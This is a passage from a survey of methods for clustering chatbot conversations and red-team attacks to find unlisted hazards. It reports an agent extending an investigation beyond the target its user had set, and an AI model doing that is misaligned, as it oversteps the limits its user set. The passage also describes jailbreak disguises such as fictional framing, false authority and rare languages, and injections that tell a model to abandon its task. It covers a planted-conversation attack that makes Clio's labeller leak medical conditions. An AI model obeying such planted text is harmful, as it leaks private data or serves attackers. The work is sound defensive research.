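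Four candidates and three places allow only four selections, but 30 candidates and 14 places allow more than 145 million. Wang and colleagues therefore use integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best set of yes-or-no choices when the costs and constraints are all linear. The cost above has a kink at m_x = 1, so it isn't linear as written. They replace it with a helper number a_x for each text and require that

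a_x ≥ 1 − m_x and a_x ≥ λ(m_x − 1)

The program minimizes the sum of the a_x, so each a_x falls to the larger of its two lower limits, which equals the penalty for that text.

### Why a rare harm loses its place

Suppose all the places but one are full. Adding a candidate lowers the loss by 1 for every text that the other categories miss, and raises it by λ for every text that they already cover. The value of the candidate is therefore

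value = u − λv

where u is the number of otherwise missed texts that it covers and v is the number of its texts that another selected category already covers.

In the example, "boredom" is true of one text and "strong emotion" of two, but once "happiness" and "sadness" are included, "boredom" is worth 1 and "strong emotion" −1. A small category can be worth more than a larger one if no other category covers its texts. But in a collection of thousands of conversations, the other categories nearly always miss some common activity.

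Three invented candidates for the last place show what happens to a hazard, again with λ at 0.5.

| Candidate | Otherwise missed texts | Texts already covered | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a translation | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| Describes a partner who controls the user's money, if no other category covers these texts | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The same description, if "asks for relationship advice" is already selected | 0 | 6 | −3 |

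The translation category scores highest by a wide margin. The hazard description in the last row is accurate and specific, but selecting it would make the result worse. Its value is negative, which is lower than the value of 0 for a description that is true of no text. This often happens with unlisted hazards, because an ordinary category usually covers them vaguely.

A version of the formula in an appendix also adds a penalty of 10 for each selected category. If the program can select fewer than K categories, it will never select a candidate that improves the score by less than 10 before the penalty, even if there are places left.

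The formula counts every text equally, however serious its content. An analyst could give each text its own weight. If the penalty for missing each of the six conversations about the controlling partner were 10 instead of 1, the candidate in the second row would be worth 60 and would be chosen. But someone has to set the weights, and a model that rates these conversations as harmless would leave their weights at 1.

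A simpler remedy is to read the rejected candidates. There are only 30 to 50 candidates in total, and the yes-or-no answers already show how many texts match each one. An analyst could read the whole list in a few minutes and look for descriptions that are rare and alarming. This list is probably more useful for finding hazards than the final categories are.

However, the model must first propose a category for the harm. As with TnT-LLM's batches, most prompts won't contain an example of a rare harm, and even when one does, the model has to use one of its eight suggestions on it. Wang and colleagues run the procedure five times and draw later proposals from texts that are still uncovered. This helps with unusual material, because removing the common texts makes the rest a larger share of what the model reads, but it helps less with a harm that a broad category already covers.

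When Wang and colleagues scored the stages separately, the score fell from 80 to 62 at selection, which suggests that the program discarded better candidates than the ones it kept. They also tested collections with groups of unequal size and found that the imbalance hurt GoalEx no more than it hurt a method based on embeddings. But the imbalance was mild, with no group close to as rare as one conversation in 1,000, and they leave small groups to future work.

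### How well GoalEx recovers known groups

Wang and colleagues tested GoalEx on collections whose true categories they knew. For goals other than grouping by topic, they used *New York Times* articles labeled by country and a collection of 1,024 synthetic texts. Claude 1.3 wrote 16 of these for each combination of four topics, four languages and four writing styles.

They compared GoalEx with a topic model and two embedding networks, each followed by k-means. One of the networks, Instructor, accepts an instruction along with the text, so they gave it the goal as its instruction. The scores are macro F1, out of 100.

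| Collection and goal | Random | Topic model | E5 embeddings | Instructor embeddings | GoalEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News by location | 13 | 40 | 55 | 54 | 76 |
| Synthetic texts by language | 27 | 83 | 27 | 25 | 97 |
| Synthetic texts by style | 27 | 25 | 27 | 25 | 31 |
| News by topic | 14 | 51 | 67 | 69 | 70 |
| DBpedia articles by topic | 11 | 51 | 72 | 82 | 71 |

The result for location is the most convincing, because the articles are real and the lead over Instructor is 22 points. The gap for language is larger, at 72 points, but the topic model scored 83 on the same task. It only counts words, which is enough to separate languages because texts in the same language share words. The embedding networks did no better than random guessing, probably because they place texts with the same meaning close together regardless of language.

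GoalEx scored only four points above random on style. The score rose to 45 when GPT-4 proposed the candidates and GPT-3.5 Turbo checked them. This suggests the 2023 models were the main limit, and much stronger ones are available now. Style can matter for hazards, for example when many accounts use the same unusual way of getting around a model's safety training.

On DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, GoalEx scored 11 points below Instructor. Wang and colleagues traced most of the difference to one mistake. GoalEx produced a single "biology" category covering both animals and plants, instead of one for each. The scoring program then had to match the animal category with a leftover category about lakes, which gave an F1 of 3.

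The GoalEx paper calls this mistake benign, and it is for someone browsing an encyclopedia. But the mistake follows directly from the selection formula. Once "biology" covers the animals, a category for animals would only add overlap, so the formula selects a different category instead. For the same reason, it would favor "family problems" over separate categories for arguments about housework and violence at home.

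None of these collections tests rare categories. Wang and colleagues balanced the news articles by topic and location, and each language or style in the synthetic collection has 256 texts. For these tests, they made GoalEx put every text into exactly one category, so the scores don't measure how well it works when it leaves texts out.

### Embeddings that follow instructions

Giving Instructor the goal had little effect on its output. Newer networks respond better to a stated goal, which weakens one of the original arguments for GoalEx. Luo and Chatziafratis tested networks on customer messages, with questions about whether a message is closer to one with the same emotion or one with the same intent. A network scores 100 if the question has no effect on its output and 200 if its output always matches the question. Networks that weren't trained on instructions scored 100, but Qwen3-Embedding,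 which was trained on them, scored 190.

They also made the older kind of network follow a goal without further training. They give a language model the text and the question, record how much attention it pays to each word just before answering, and give the words that received more attention more weight in the embedding. On the news articles, this raised the score for grouping by location by 15 to 27 points out of 100.

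For four of the five networks, however, the gain was two to six times larger for articles that named the country or its people than for articles that only implied the place. The same may well be true of hazards. A message that says "he hit me" might move to the correct group, while one that only hints at the violence might stay where it was.

Some goals also remain harder than others. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of bibliographic tasks, found that embedding networks followed search instructions to a useful degree when they concerned a text's subject, but not when they concerned its form or intended audience. The test can't fully distinguish a failure to follow instructions from a lack of clear signals in the texts.

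An analyst could now run k-means with a goal in mind and get reasonable groups for many purposes, with far less computation than it would take to ask a question about every pair of text and description. The groups would still need labels, and each text would still belong to only one group.

### A third of the texts left out

Wang and colleagues also ran GoalEx on 12 open-ended problems, such as grouping debate arguments, customer reviews and model errors, where nobody had written the correct categories in advance. On average, the selected categories covered 66% of the texts, and 60% of the texts matched exactly one category.

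This is a bad result by the standard Wan and colleagues apply to TnT-LLM, which covered over 99.5% of its conversations. Wang and colleagues argue that leaving a text uncovered can be better than forcing it into a group where it doesn't belong. K-means had to assign every message to a group, and it put the message about being hit by a partner with the programming questions.

The reply is persuasive for hazard finding. Uncovered texts at least show that the categories are incomplete, and an analyst can collect them all and examine them together, but nothing similar flags a text that is in the wrong category.

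However, 34% is too much to read, since it would be 85,000 conversations in a collection of 250,000. Many of these would be uncovered for uninteresting reasons, either because the model was uncertain and answered no or because the text matched a sensible candidate that lost at the selection stage. An analyst can immediately pull out the texts that match a losing candidate, because the answers are already stored. Running the method again on the remaining texts would help to sort them.

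Some hazards would also be in the covered texts. The conversations about a controlling partner that match "asks for relationship advice" count as covered, because the description is true of them. Reviewing the uncovered texts can help find material that resembles nothing else, but it is a poor way to find harms within ordinary requests.

Current models can be quite good at deciding that a text fits no category. Löwe and Silcock's method, which accepts a free-text goal and lets its classifier answer "none", classified 5,500 requests to a digital assistant, 1,000 of which people had marked as outside all 150 categories. In one run, the classifier left out 891 of those 1,000 and only 96 of the 4,500 that belonged to a category, so about 90% of its exclusions were correct.

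In another run on the same requests, however, the system found patterns among the outside requests and created categories for them, such as general trivia and household advice. The classifier put 711 of the 1,000 into categories. This lowered the adjusted Rand index because the benchmark treats it as a serious error, but it is close to ideal for someone looking for unlisted hazards, who needs a method that finds groups among the leftovers.

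### Nesting by recursion

GoalEx produces a flat list of categories. To build a tree, Wang and colleagues run it on the whole collection, then again within each category that has more than 20 texts. Their published code builds two levels by default, with eight categories at each split, which gives up to 8 broad categories and 64 narrow ones.

Recursion partly offsets the bias against small groups. As with TnT-LLM, a rare harm can make up a larger share of the texts inside a category. In GoalEx, there are also fewer descriptions of large groups that could be selected instead of the description of that harm. The rule about 20 texts matters little because a person can read all the texts in a category that small.

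But each run is done without reference to the others, so two runs can produce the same category. In one of the published trees, a category about a "cycle of violence" appears at two levels. A reader can't tell from the labels whether the lower one is narrower or just a repeat.

Overlapping branches cause a similar problem. The letter about new locks could match both "asks for help with a letter" and "asks about housing", and the second run might then find violence by a partner in both branches. This makes the hazard easier to find, but adding the two counts would count some conversations twice.

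Coverage also shrinks at every level. If the second run covered 66% of the texts it received, as the first did on average, about 44% of the collection would reach a narrow category. TnT-LLM adds levels in the same way but covers a higher share of texts, so fewer would drop out.

### Later methods that take a goal

One of the GoalEx researchers, Ruiqi Zhong, later led work on a successor that treats small groups better. In Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, each cluster again has a plain-language description, but the method judges a set of descriptions by how probable they make the texts. If a description is true of n texts, each text in its cluster has a probability of 1/n. A text that fits nowhere goes to a "background cluster" that contains the whole collection of N texts, where its probability is only 1/N. The loss for each text is the negative logarithm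 of its probability, so moving n texts from the background into their own cluster lowers the loss by

n × log(N / n)

Each text counts for more when its cluster is small. The next table compares this with the GoalEx formula for a collection of 2,048 texts, using natural logarithms and λ = 0.5.

| What the description covers | Value in GoalEx | Value in the 2024 method |
|---|---|---|
| 200 texts that no other category covers | 200 | 465 |
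| 20 texts that no other category covers | 20 | 93 |
| 20 texts inside a selected category of 200 | −10 | 46 |

The large group still has the higher value, but by a factor of 5 instead of 10. The more important difference is in the last row, where a specific description within a broader category has a negative value in GoalEx and a positive one here, so "describes a controlling partner" could be included alongside "asks for relationship advice".

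Zhong and colleagues tested the method on five collections with known topics, where its average F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.62 for GoalEx. The advantage for small groups follows from the formula, but these tests don't measure it. They mention banning unforeseen harmful uses as one reason to build such taxonomies. They also applied the method to the first messages of 2,048 WildChat conversations, making six clusters and then splitting each cluster of more than 32 messages into four. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would appear about twice in a sample of that size. Zhong and colleagues say the method is slow and some of its descriptions are redundant.

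*LogiPart* (Tavares, 2025) focuses mainly on speed. A language model on the analyst's own computer reads small samples and proposes statements for dividing the collection, level by level. A second kind of model, which needs less computation and is trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then checks each statement against every text. This keeps the most useful part of GoalEx, checking each description against the whole collection, and makes it practical for much larger collections. The language model can still propose a statement about a rare harm only if that harm appears in one of the small samples.

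Sampling can favor rare material. *ClusterFusion* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) first divides the texts with k-means, then draws the same number from each group for the model to read. Suppose 30 of 10,000 texts involve the same harm. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about three of them. If k-means made 50 groups and put the harm in its own group, a balanced sample of the same size would contain 20. If k-means spread the 30 texts over several groups, most of this benefit would disappear.

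There is little evidence yet on how much the balancing helps, because four of the five collections in the experiments were small enough for the model to read in full. On 406 comments about a video announcing OpenAI's Codex, GPT-4o was 66% accurate when it wrote the categories itself and 80% accurate when Xu and colleagues gave it the correct ones. On banking questions, the figures were 68% and 89%. GPT-4o was fairly reliable at assigning texts to good categories. The larger losses came from writing the list of categories, and finding an unlisted hazard depends on that step.

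A stated goal can also make results worse. Xu and colleagues describe telling the model to put off-topic remarks, such as those about the presenter's beard, in one low-priority category. This leaves room for more useful categories, but an analyst who did the same with chatbot conversations would be deciding in advance what is unimportant. When Löwe and Silcock removed the goal from their system, the adjusted Rand index fell from 0.81 to 0.39 on the requests with 150 categories, but rose from 0.55 to 0.68 on another set of requests sorted by intent.

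Their 2026 system has no formula that penalizes small groups, but a model's judgement sometimes has the same effect. In a collection of 4,156 question titles from 121 websites, the system correctly created separate categories for three blockchain platforms. Two of them had only 19 and 15 titles, and fewer than half of those titles named the platform. A checking model found too few clear examples in its samples, so the system merged all three into one category about smart contracts. The checking model would likewise find few clear examples in a group of 15 conversations that mostly hint at a harm.

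## Clustering red-team attacks instead of ordinary conversations

Rare harms are hard to find in ordinary traffic because recipes, homework and code far outnumber them. A collection of red-team attacks contains little of that material, so unlisted hazards may be easier to find there. But attacks also differ from ordinary conversations in other ways, several of which can make the clusters misleading.

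### What changes when the texts are attacks

Nearly every text in a red-team dataset is a request for something harmful, and the exceptions are mostly noise, so a concern rating no longer helps much in choosing what to read first. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which teams attacked an AI email assistant with prompt injections, which are instructions placed in a text that an AI system will read. Contestants also sent messages that weren't attacks to observe the defenses. In one part of the data, a language model classified 104,583 submissions as injections, 9,452 as not injections, and 23,911 as unclear.

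An attack also combines the harm its writer wants with a technique for getting it, and the two vary separately. Someone who wants help secretly tracking a partner might ask directly, present the request as part of a story, or pose as a police officer. Other people use the same disguises to ask for help with scams.

Near-copies are common in red-team data. The contest's 461,640 submissions contained only 208,095 different prompts, partly because teams tried the same prompt on several levels. AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests that other researchers reuse. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that fewer than 90% of them were unique, even when it counted two requests as duplicates only if their similarity was above 0.99.

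Copies distort k-means because every copy adds to the sum of squared distances that the algorithm minimizes. Suppose 900 copies of one template form two tight clumps, each 1 unit from their shared average, and 10 attacks that seek an unlisted harm lie together 8 units from the nearest center. An extra center could lower the sum by 900 × 1² = 900 if it separated the clumps, or by about 10 × 8² = 640 if it went to the rare attacks, so splitting the copies would lower the sum more. If analysts first kept only one copy in 100, splitting the copies would lower the sum by only 9, and the extra center would go to the rare attacks.

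The number of copies and their sources are still worth recording. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed 15,387 prompt injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. A template that appeared 1,023 times was far more widespread than one that appeared 1,463 times, because the first was on 1,018 hosts (roughly, websites) and the second was on two. For crowdworkers' attacks, the equivalent of counting hosts would be to count people instead of texts.

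In ordinary traffic, the size of a cluster shows roughly how often people do something, but in a red-team collection it mostly reflects what testers were inclined to try and what their employers requested and paid for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some instructions asked testers for any bad behavior at all, while others named a single risk and its subcategories. They conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is a design decision rather than a finding.

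Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that the wording of instructions affects how often attacks succeed. They rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave the resulting 45 versions to an attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five other models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. The experiment did not measure how many kinds of harm the attacks uncovered.

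Choices made in earlier datasets also carry over into later ones. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with researchers who reused AdvBench and another dataset, and with them those datasets' categories of harm. One interviewee built a new dataset about stigmas, but kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the US. No clustering method could find a cluster in his data about a stigma he had left out.

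### Anthropic's map of crowdworkers' attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) published 38,961 attacks that 324 US crowdworkers made on Anthropic's models of the time. The workers got a short list of example topics but otherwise chose what to try. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template for insults, changing a word or two each time. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

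To map the attacks, the team ran each transcript through its largest model and averaged one inner layer's outputs across all tokens to get a single embedding per transcript. They then plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep similar transcripts close together. The team read attacks from the plot, drew ellipses around the clusters they noticed and named the clusters by hand, without arranging them into a hierarchy.

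Because the embedding is an average over the whole transcript, long replies can outweigh short attacks. If a worker wrote 40 words and the assistant answered with 360, the worker's words would contribute only a tenth of the average. Two attacks with the same aim could then end up far apart because the assistant refused one and answered the other at length. The workers had written a short description of each attack before starting, and clustering those descriptions would probably have shown more clearly which harms the workers were after.

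Even so, the map showed some small groups, including one of attacks about animal abuse and another of subtle attempts to get misinformation, which surprised the team. A larger cluster contained 916 attempts to get personal information, and the team used it to decide what to filter out before publishing the data. None of these was clearly a new hazard. Animal abuse, for example, was already one of the team's tags in a separate review.

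In that review, three people read each of 1,000 attacks and gave it up to two of 20 tags. The team had compiled the tags from published taxonomies, industry guidelines and the 100 most harmful conversations in the data. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, nonviolent unethical behavior such as lying, and bullying. "Other" was also common, which Ganguli and colleagues took as a sign that a fixed list was unlikely to be complete. The attacks tagged "Other" were the obvious ones to cluster next.

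Selecting only successful attacks for clustering would also have been unreliable, because the reviewers and the original attackers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Their agreement on a five-point scale was only 0.32, measured by a version of kappa for several raters.

No worker tried to obtain harmful code, although the models had learned from computer code. The published attacks also contained no examples of asking a model to play a malicious character, which Anthropic's own staff found worked. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyzes a later challenge in which impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 dialogues, or 51%. Publicity probably contributed a lot to the technique's growth, since people try what they have heard works. The later challenge lacked attacks that a computer program optimizes automatically, because participants did not have the time and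 resources for them.

### WildTeaming's tactics from real chats

Two years after Anthropic's map, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched for attacks in real conversations, where no employer had told users what to try. For *WildTeaming at Scale*, they started with WildChat and a second public collection of about a million conversations. They selected single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, then ran the prompts through a model with little safety training. They kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that led to harmful replies.

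The researchers read around 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then wrote out, for every prompt, the plain request underneath the disguise and listed the tactics in use, including any that seemed new. It named and defined each new tactic.

This produced 105,438 tactics, or about six per prompt, many of them duplicates. To merge the duplicates, Jiang and colleagues embedded the tactics' definitions and clustered them with a similarity threshold of 0.75. They used definitions because the same tactic often had very different names. This gave a flat list of 5,688 clusters. GPT-4 had named the tactics individually before the clustering, so the names did not have to summarize a varied cluster.

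The open-ended search succeeded in finding some tactics that earlier work had not documented systematically, such as adding a disclaimer or hiding the harm in humor. But GPT-4 was told to look for new tactics in every prompt, and a model with that instruction tends to find some. The two sources yielded 2,526 and 3,903 clusters separately and 5,688 together, which suggests that they shared only about 740. Either the two groups of users behaved very differently, or the clustering threshold split many tactics into several clusters.

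A flat list of 5,688 clusters is too long to read carefully, and the 20 largest make up only a small fraction of the whole, so someone looking for hazards would need parent categories. Jiang and colleagues had little need for an overview because they mainly wanted material for generating test attacks and training safer models.

The filtering is a more serious limitation for finding hazards. The moderation tool had to flag a conversation, and a second classifier had to judge the new reply harmful. The team accepted conversations in which the tool had flagged only the original reply, because the tool sometimes missed subtle requests. But a harm that neither classifier recognized would not have reached GPT-4.

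### Grouping by harm or by technique

Jiang and colleagues grouped attacks by technique, while Ganguli and colleagues' map mostly shows harms. In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 attacks, grouping by technique can hide 30 that seek an unlisted harm, secretly tracking a partner, while grouping by harm can hide 30 that use an uncommon technique, writing in a rare language.

| Harm sought | Fictional setting | False authority | Rare language | Total |
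|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 300 | 188 | 12 | 500 |
| Weapons | 268 | 188 | 14 | 470 |
| Secretly tracking a partner | 18 | 8 | 4 | 30 |
| Total | 586 | 384 | 30 | 1,000 |

If analysts group by technique, the 18 attacks about tracking a partner make up 3% of the attacks with a fictional setting. The label "Uses a fictional setting" would be accurate, but readers would not suspect a new harm from it. Tracking a partner can get its own cluster if analysts group by harm instead, but the rare language then accounts for only 2% of the scams and 3% of the weapons attacks.

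Clustering red-team attacks by harm is better for finding unlisted hazards, while clustering them by technique is more useful for repairing safeguards, because one repair may block a disguise that attackers use for many different harms.

The web injections are even more lopsided than this example. About 99% use the same basic technique, telling the model to abandon its task, so grouping by technique would produce one enormous cluster. Their purposes vary far more. About 4,000 are meant to protect a site's data, 3,000 to identify AI bots and 1,500 to manipulate reputations. Part of the uniformity in technique comes from the search, since Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 known phrases, including many variants of that instruction. An injection with an entirely new technique would probably contain none of these phrases.

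Embedding whole attacks gives the analyst no control over whether they are grouped by harm or by technique. A long story around a one-line request will probably place an attack near other stories, while a brief disguise will leave it near other attacks on the same subject. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports a similar problem with models' ordinary mistakes. Embeddings of the prompts alone grouped the mistakes by topic and mixed different causes of failure, so the method adds a description of the error to each text before embedding it.

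Analysts can choose whether to group attacks by request or by disguise. They can extract the two separately, as GPT-4 did for Jiang and colleagues, or state the basis for grouping in a goal instruction. They could then build one tree from the requests and another from the disguises, and count how often each request category occurs with each disguise category.

An attack's content and its disguise are not always easy to separate. One of the most common clusters in *WildTeaming at Scale* concerns giving the model a sexual character, which describes the content as much as the disguise. One of the 35 original tactics is making a rare harmful request, which has nothing to do with disguise. It could be the most useful tactic on the list for finding hazards, because requests for unlisted harms would tend to fall under it.

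Techniques also overlap more than harms do. An attacker may combine a story, a false identity and a demand for a particular format in one message. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on attacks and defenses, gives each method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations. K-means assigns each text to only one group, so it suits Jiang and colleagues' individual tactics better than whole attacks.

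### New harms among the "Other" answers

The best recent example is *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generation conducted with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India. Students tried to make image models fail and submitted 26,139 pairs of a prompt and a harmful image. The submission form asked about the harm and the attack method in separate questions, so nobody had to separate them later. Both questions had an "Other" option with space for a comment.

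The researchers clustered this material in two ways. For an overview, they embedded all the unique prompts and ran HDBSCAN, which found 10 clusters. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled them. With more than 20,000 prompts, these clusters were necessarily broad. Some covered themes found in every region, such as violence and professions, while others were specific to one region or country.

The new harms came from the comments under "Other". Gemini 3 Pro read the prompts and comments from each region except Nigeria, where students had left very few comments. It produced 60 themes per region in three rounds of 20, with up to 10 prompts in each theme. Two researchers read the contents of these clusters, ignored the names Gemini had given them, and wrote their own categories.

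Rastogi and colleagues call one of these categories normative dissonance, in which an image breaks the norms of the community it depicts. Students objected to pictures of visitors wearing sandals in a temple, a national flag used as a blanket, and Ga fishermen in Ghana at sea on a Tuesday, which is taboo. They also flagged bad omens, such as a broken mirror. The form's options, like most safety lists for images, focus on violence, hate, stereotypes and sexual content.

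The organizers of Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online challenge with the same form, had already noted images of people eating food that their religion forbids. But the groups for omens, taboos and local customs appear to meet all three conditions for finding a hazard: earlier lists lacked them, people checked the contents and wrote the labels, and outsiders can read the published prompts and comments. Some of the examples may not be harms that a model should prevent, and Rastogi and colleagues leave open how models should respond.

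The comments were essential. For example, a prompt asking for a man waving looks harmless, and so does the picture. The problem is clear only from the student's explanation that waving with the left hand is frowned upon locally. Clustering the prompts alone would have grouped this one with other requests for pictures of people, and even a very capable model might not have noticed anything wrong.

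Gemini's clusters could hold at most 1,800 prompts across the three regions, where students had commented on about 4,000 submissions. Some of those submissions shared a prompt, but the two researchers probably never saw a large share of the comments. Rastogi and colleagues also warn that Gemini may have systematically missed themes, especially non-Western ones. This search would also have missed a new harm if the student had chosen the nearest listed option instead of "Other".

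The team stopped after three rounds because the themes had begun to overlap, which they took as a sign that few were left. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that new topics can become rare while many remain. They collected more than 5,000 harmful texts from one model in a single subcategory, and new topics became rare after about 3,000. GPT-5.5 then suggested 100 topics outside those already found, and the original model could write about all of them.

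*Going PLACES* also shows how much one person can distort a map. On a combined map of both collections, many of Adversarial Nibbler's prompts formed a large area that the students' prompts didn't reach. Most of that area came from just one of Adversarial Nibbler's 104 participants, but a reader could easily mistake it for a major theme that the universities had missed.

### Why there is still no tree of attacks

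No published system has yet turned a collection of red-team attacks into a nested taxonomy labeled by a language model. Clio built parent categories from flagged conversations, but those conversations came from ordinary use of Claude, and many of the users were probably not attempting an attack. The table shows how far the other projects got toward such a taxonomy.

| Project | What it grouped | How the groups formed | Who named them | Levels |
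|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Whole transcripts | By eye, on a map | People | One |
| Jiang and colleagues | Definitions of tactics | Similarity of embeddings | GPT-4, before grouping | One |
| Rastogi and colleagues, all prompts | Prompts | HDBSCAN | Gemini 2.5 Flash | One |
| Rastogi and colleagues, "Other" answers | Prompts and comments | Gemini 3 Pro | People | One |
| Ma and colleagues | Harmful model outputs | Topic model, then GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, under fixed categories | Three |

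Ma and colleagues come closest to a full tree. They sorted 80,539 harmful texts from 23 models into 15 categories and 57 subcategories. A topic model found finer topics, which GPT-5.5 combined into 131 named clusters. These clusters are much more detailed than the categories. Those for financial scams, for instance, correspond to known types of fraud. But the texts are model outputs rather than attackers' prompts, and people defined the two upper levels in advance from standards and company policies. Because each text belonged to one of the 57 subcategories from the start, the tree could reveal new varieties of known harms but was unlikely to reveal an entirely new kind of harm.

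Other papers include the missing steps. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a model writes categories for ordinary mistakes by AI models, then divides each into subcategories. The prompt includes the parent category's name and an instruction to write subcategories that go beyond it, which should reduce the repeated labels that GoalEx sometimes produces. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) groups robots' failures without preset labels, but leaves hierarchical clustering to future work.

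Clustering can also expose safety failures that involve no attacker. *Taxi* (2026) groups the individual steps that AI agents take, and reports five cases in which a cluster revealed a problem that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. In one, an agent extended an investigation beyond the target its user had set. This was a new instance of a familiar hazard, but it suggests that a tree of attacks should include what the system did as well as what the attacker wrote.

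The gap may exist because a detailed public tree of techniques would help attackers, and companies could well have private ones. That concern applies less to a tree of harms, which could describe what went wrong without explaining how to repeat it.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* built such a tree from Reddit posts about AI harms. A language model wrote the nested categories without starting from an expert list, and could place a post in more than one of them. The researchers compared the tree with existing taxonomies and found that the expert categories it lacked were mainly abstract ones, such as AI welfare and the centralization of power, which people rarely post about as personal experiences. A tree of red-team attacks would probably instead lack harms that develop over months of friendly conversation, because a tester who tries to make a model misbehave in a few messages is unlikely to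 produce them.

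## Google's Urania and what privacy protection costs

Analysts can confirm a hazard most easily when its label is specific and they can read the conversations behind it. But specific labels and small groups also make individual users easier to identify, so protecting privacy makes hazards harder to find. Anthropic's Clio relies on filters that usually remove private details. Google's Urania adds random noise, which lets its designers prove a limit on what the output reveals.

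### Clio's four filters

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Anthropic tells both the summarizing model and the labelling model to leave out private details. Minimum cluster sizes and a final audit by another model are meant to catch what gets through.

Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. To test the layers, they had a model rate 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and they considered 3 or more acceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the cluster labels scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The auditing model was correct on about 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

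The audit does little to hide hazards. Its prompt gives a discussion of a user's suicidal thoughts a 5, because a sensitive topic alone identifies nobody. Removing names hides more. If 200 accounts ask for threatening messages to the same woman, the summaries will describe threatening messages but won't show that they share a target.

### An attack on the filters

The 5,000 conversations came from ordinary users who weren't trying to defeat the filters. Annamalai and colleagues tested an outside attacker who knows a few facts about a person, adds conversations to the data, and reads the resulting labels. The attacker designs these conversations to join the target's cluster and make the labelling model reveal the target's medical condition.

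They attacked a local copy of Clio and used no real patients. For each of 100 targets, they added one artificial medical conversation to 1,000 real ones from WildChat. In an early version of the paper, an attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom found the right condition in 39% of cases when the copy ran on Claude models. A language model that guessed from the same facts without seeing any labels was right in 22%.

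When the copy ran on Qwen models, success approached 100% as the number of known symptoms increased. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the success rate was 63%, but guessing alone reached 50% in that case. The version for the NeurIPS 2026 conference reports success in up to 65% of cases from one symptom, with almost no wrong answers.

Larger runs were safer. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attack's success rate fell to 54% with 10,000 conversations and 52% with 100,000. At the largest size, the attack still exposed two of the 100 targets. The auditing model didn't help at any point. Of the 205 clusters that revealed a condition, it rated none a 1 or 2 and more than half a 5. It treated age, gender and a common illness as generic details, although the combination can identify a person.

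Anthropic acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it presented its pilot with outside researchers and published cluster summaries from the pilot. Outside auditors of the pilot could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who knows a study's design and adds conversations to it. They think Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to add enough conversations.

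In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Ted says that Clio may not need a mathematical guarantee if its output stays inside the company, but that Anthropic's privacy analysis didn't rely on that condition. The argument for going without a guarantee is weaker now that Anthropic has published results from the pilot.

If planted text can make a labelling model reveal a secret, similar text might also make it give harmful conversations a harmless label, which would make hazards harder to find. Annamalai and colleagues did not test this.

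### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the output of an analysis. Imagine running an analysis twice, once with a particular conversation in the data and once without it. The analysis includes some randomness, so each possible output has a certain probability in each run. Differential privacy requires these probabilities to be close:

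P(output with the conversation) ≤ e^ε · P(output without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two runs swapped. The number ε, called the privacy budget, sets how far apart the probabilities can be, and δ is a tiny extra allowance, such as 0.00001. Since e is about 2.718, a budget of 0.04 lets a probability grow by about 4%, a budget of 1 by a factor of 2.7, and a budget of 5 by a factor of 148.

For example, an analyst could count the conversations that mention a violent partner, add a random whole number, positive or negative, and publish the result. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the standard method gives these probabilities.

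| Published count | If the true count is 0 | If the true count is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 17% |
| 1 | 17% | 46% |
| 2 | 6% | 17% |

Because differential privacy adds noise to the counts, a reader who sees a published count of 1 can't be sure that any such conversation exists. The noise doesn't grow with the data, so it would hardly affect a count of 10,000, and common behavior remains visible.

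*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) explains two properties that Urania depends on. Privacy budgets add up, so two steps with a budget of 1 each have a total budget of 2. Further processing of a private result keeps the privacy guarantee as long as it doesn't use the original data again, so a language model can turn private keywords into a label without using more of the budget.

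### One conversation or one person

The privacy guarantee covers whatever the designers define as one record. Knop and Liu at one point describe the budget as limiting the influence of a single user's contributions, but in *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove the guarantee only for adding or removing one conversation. They leave protecting all of a user's conversations to future work.

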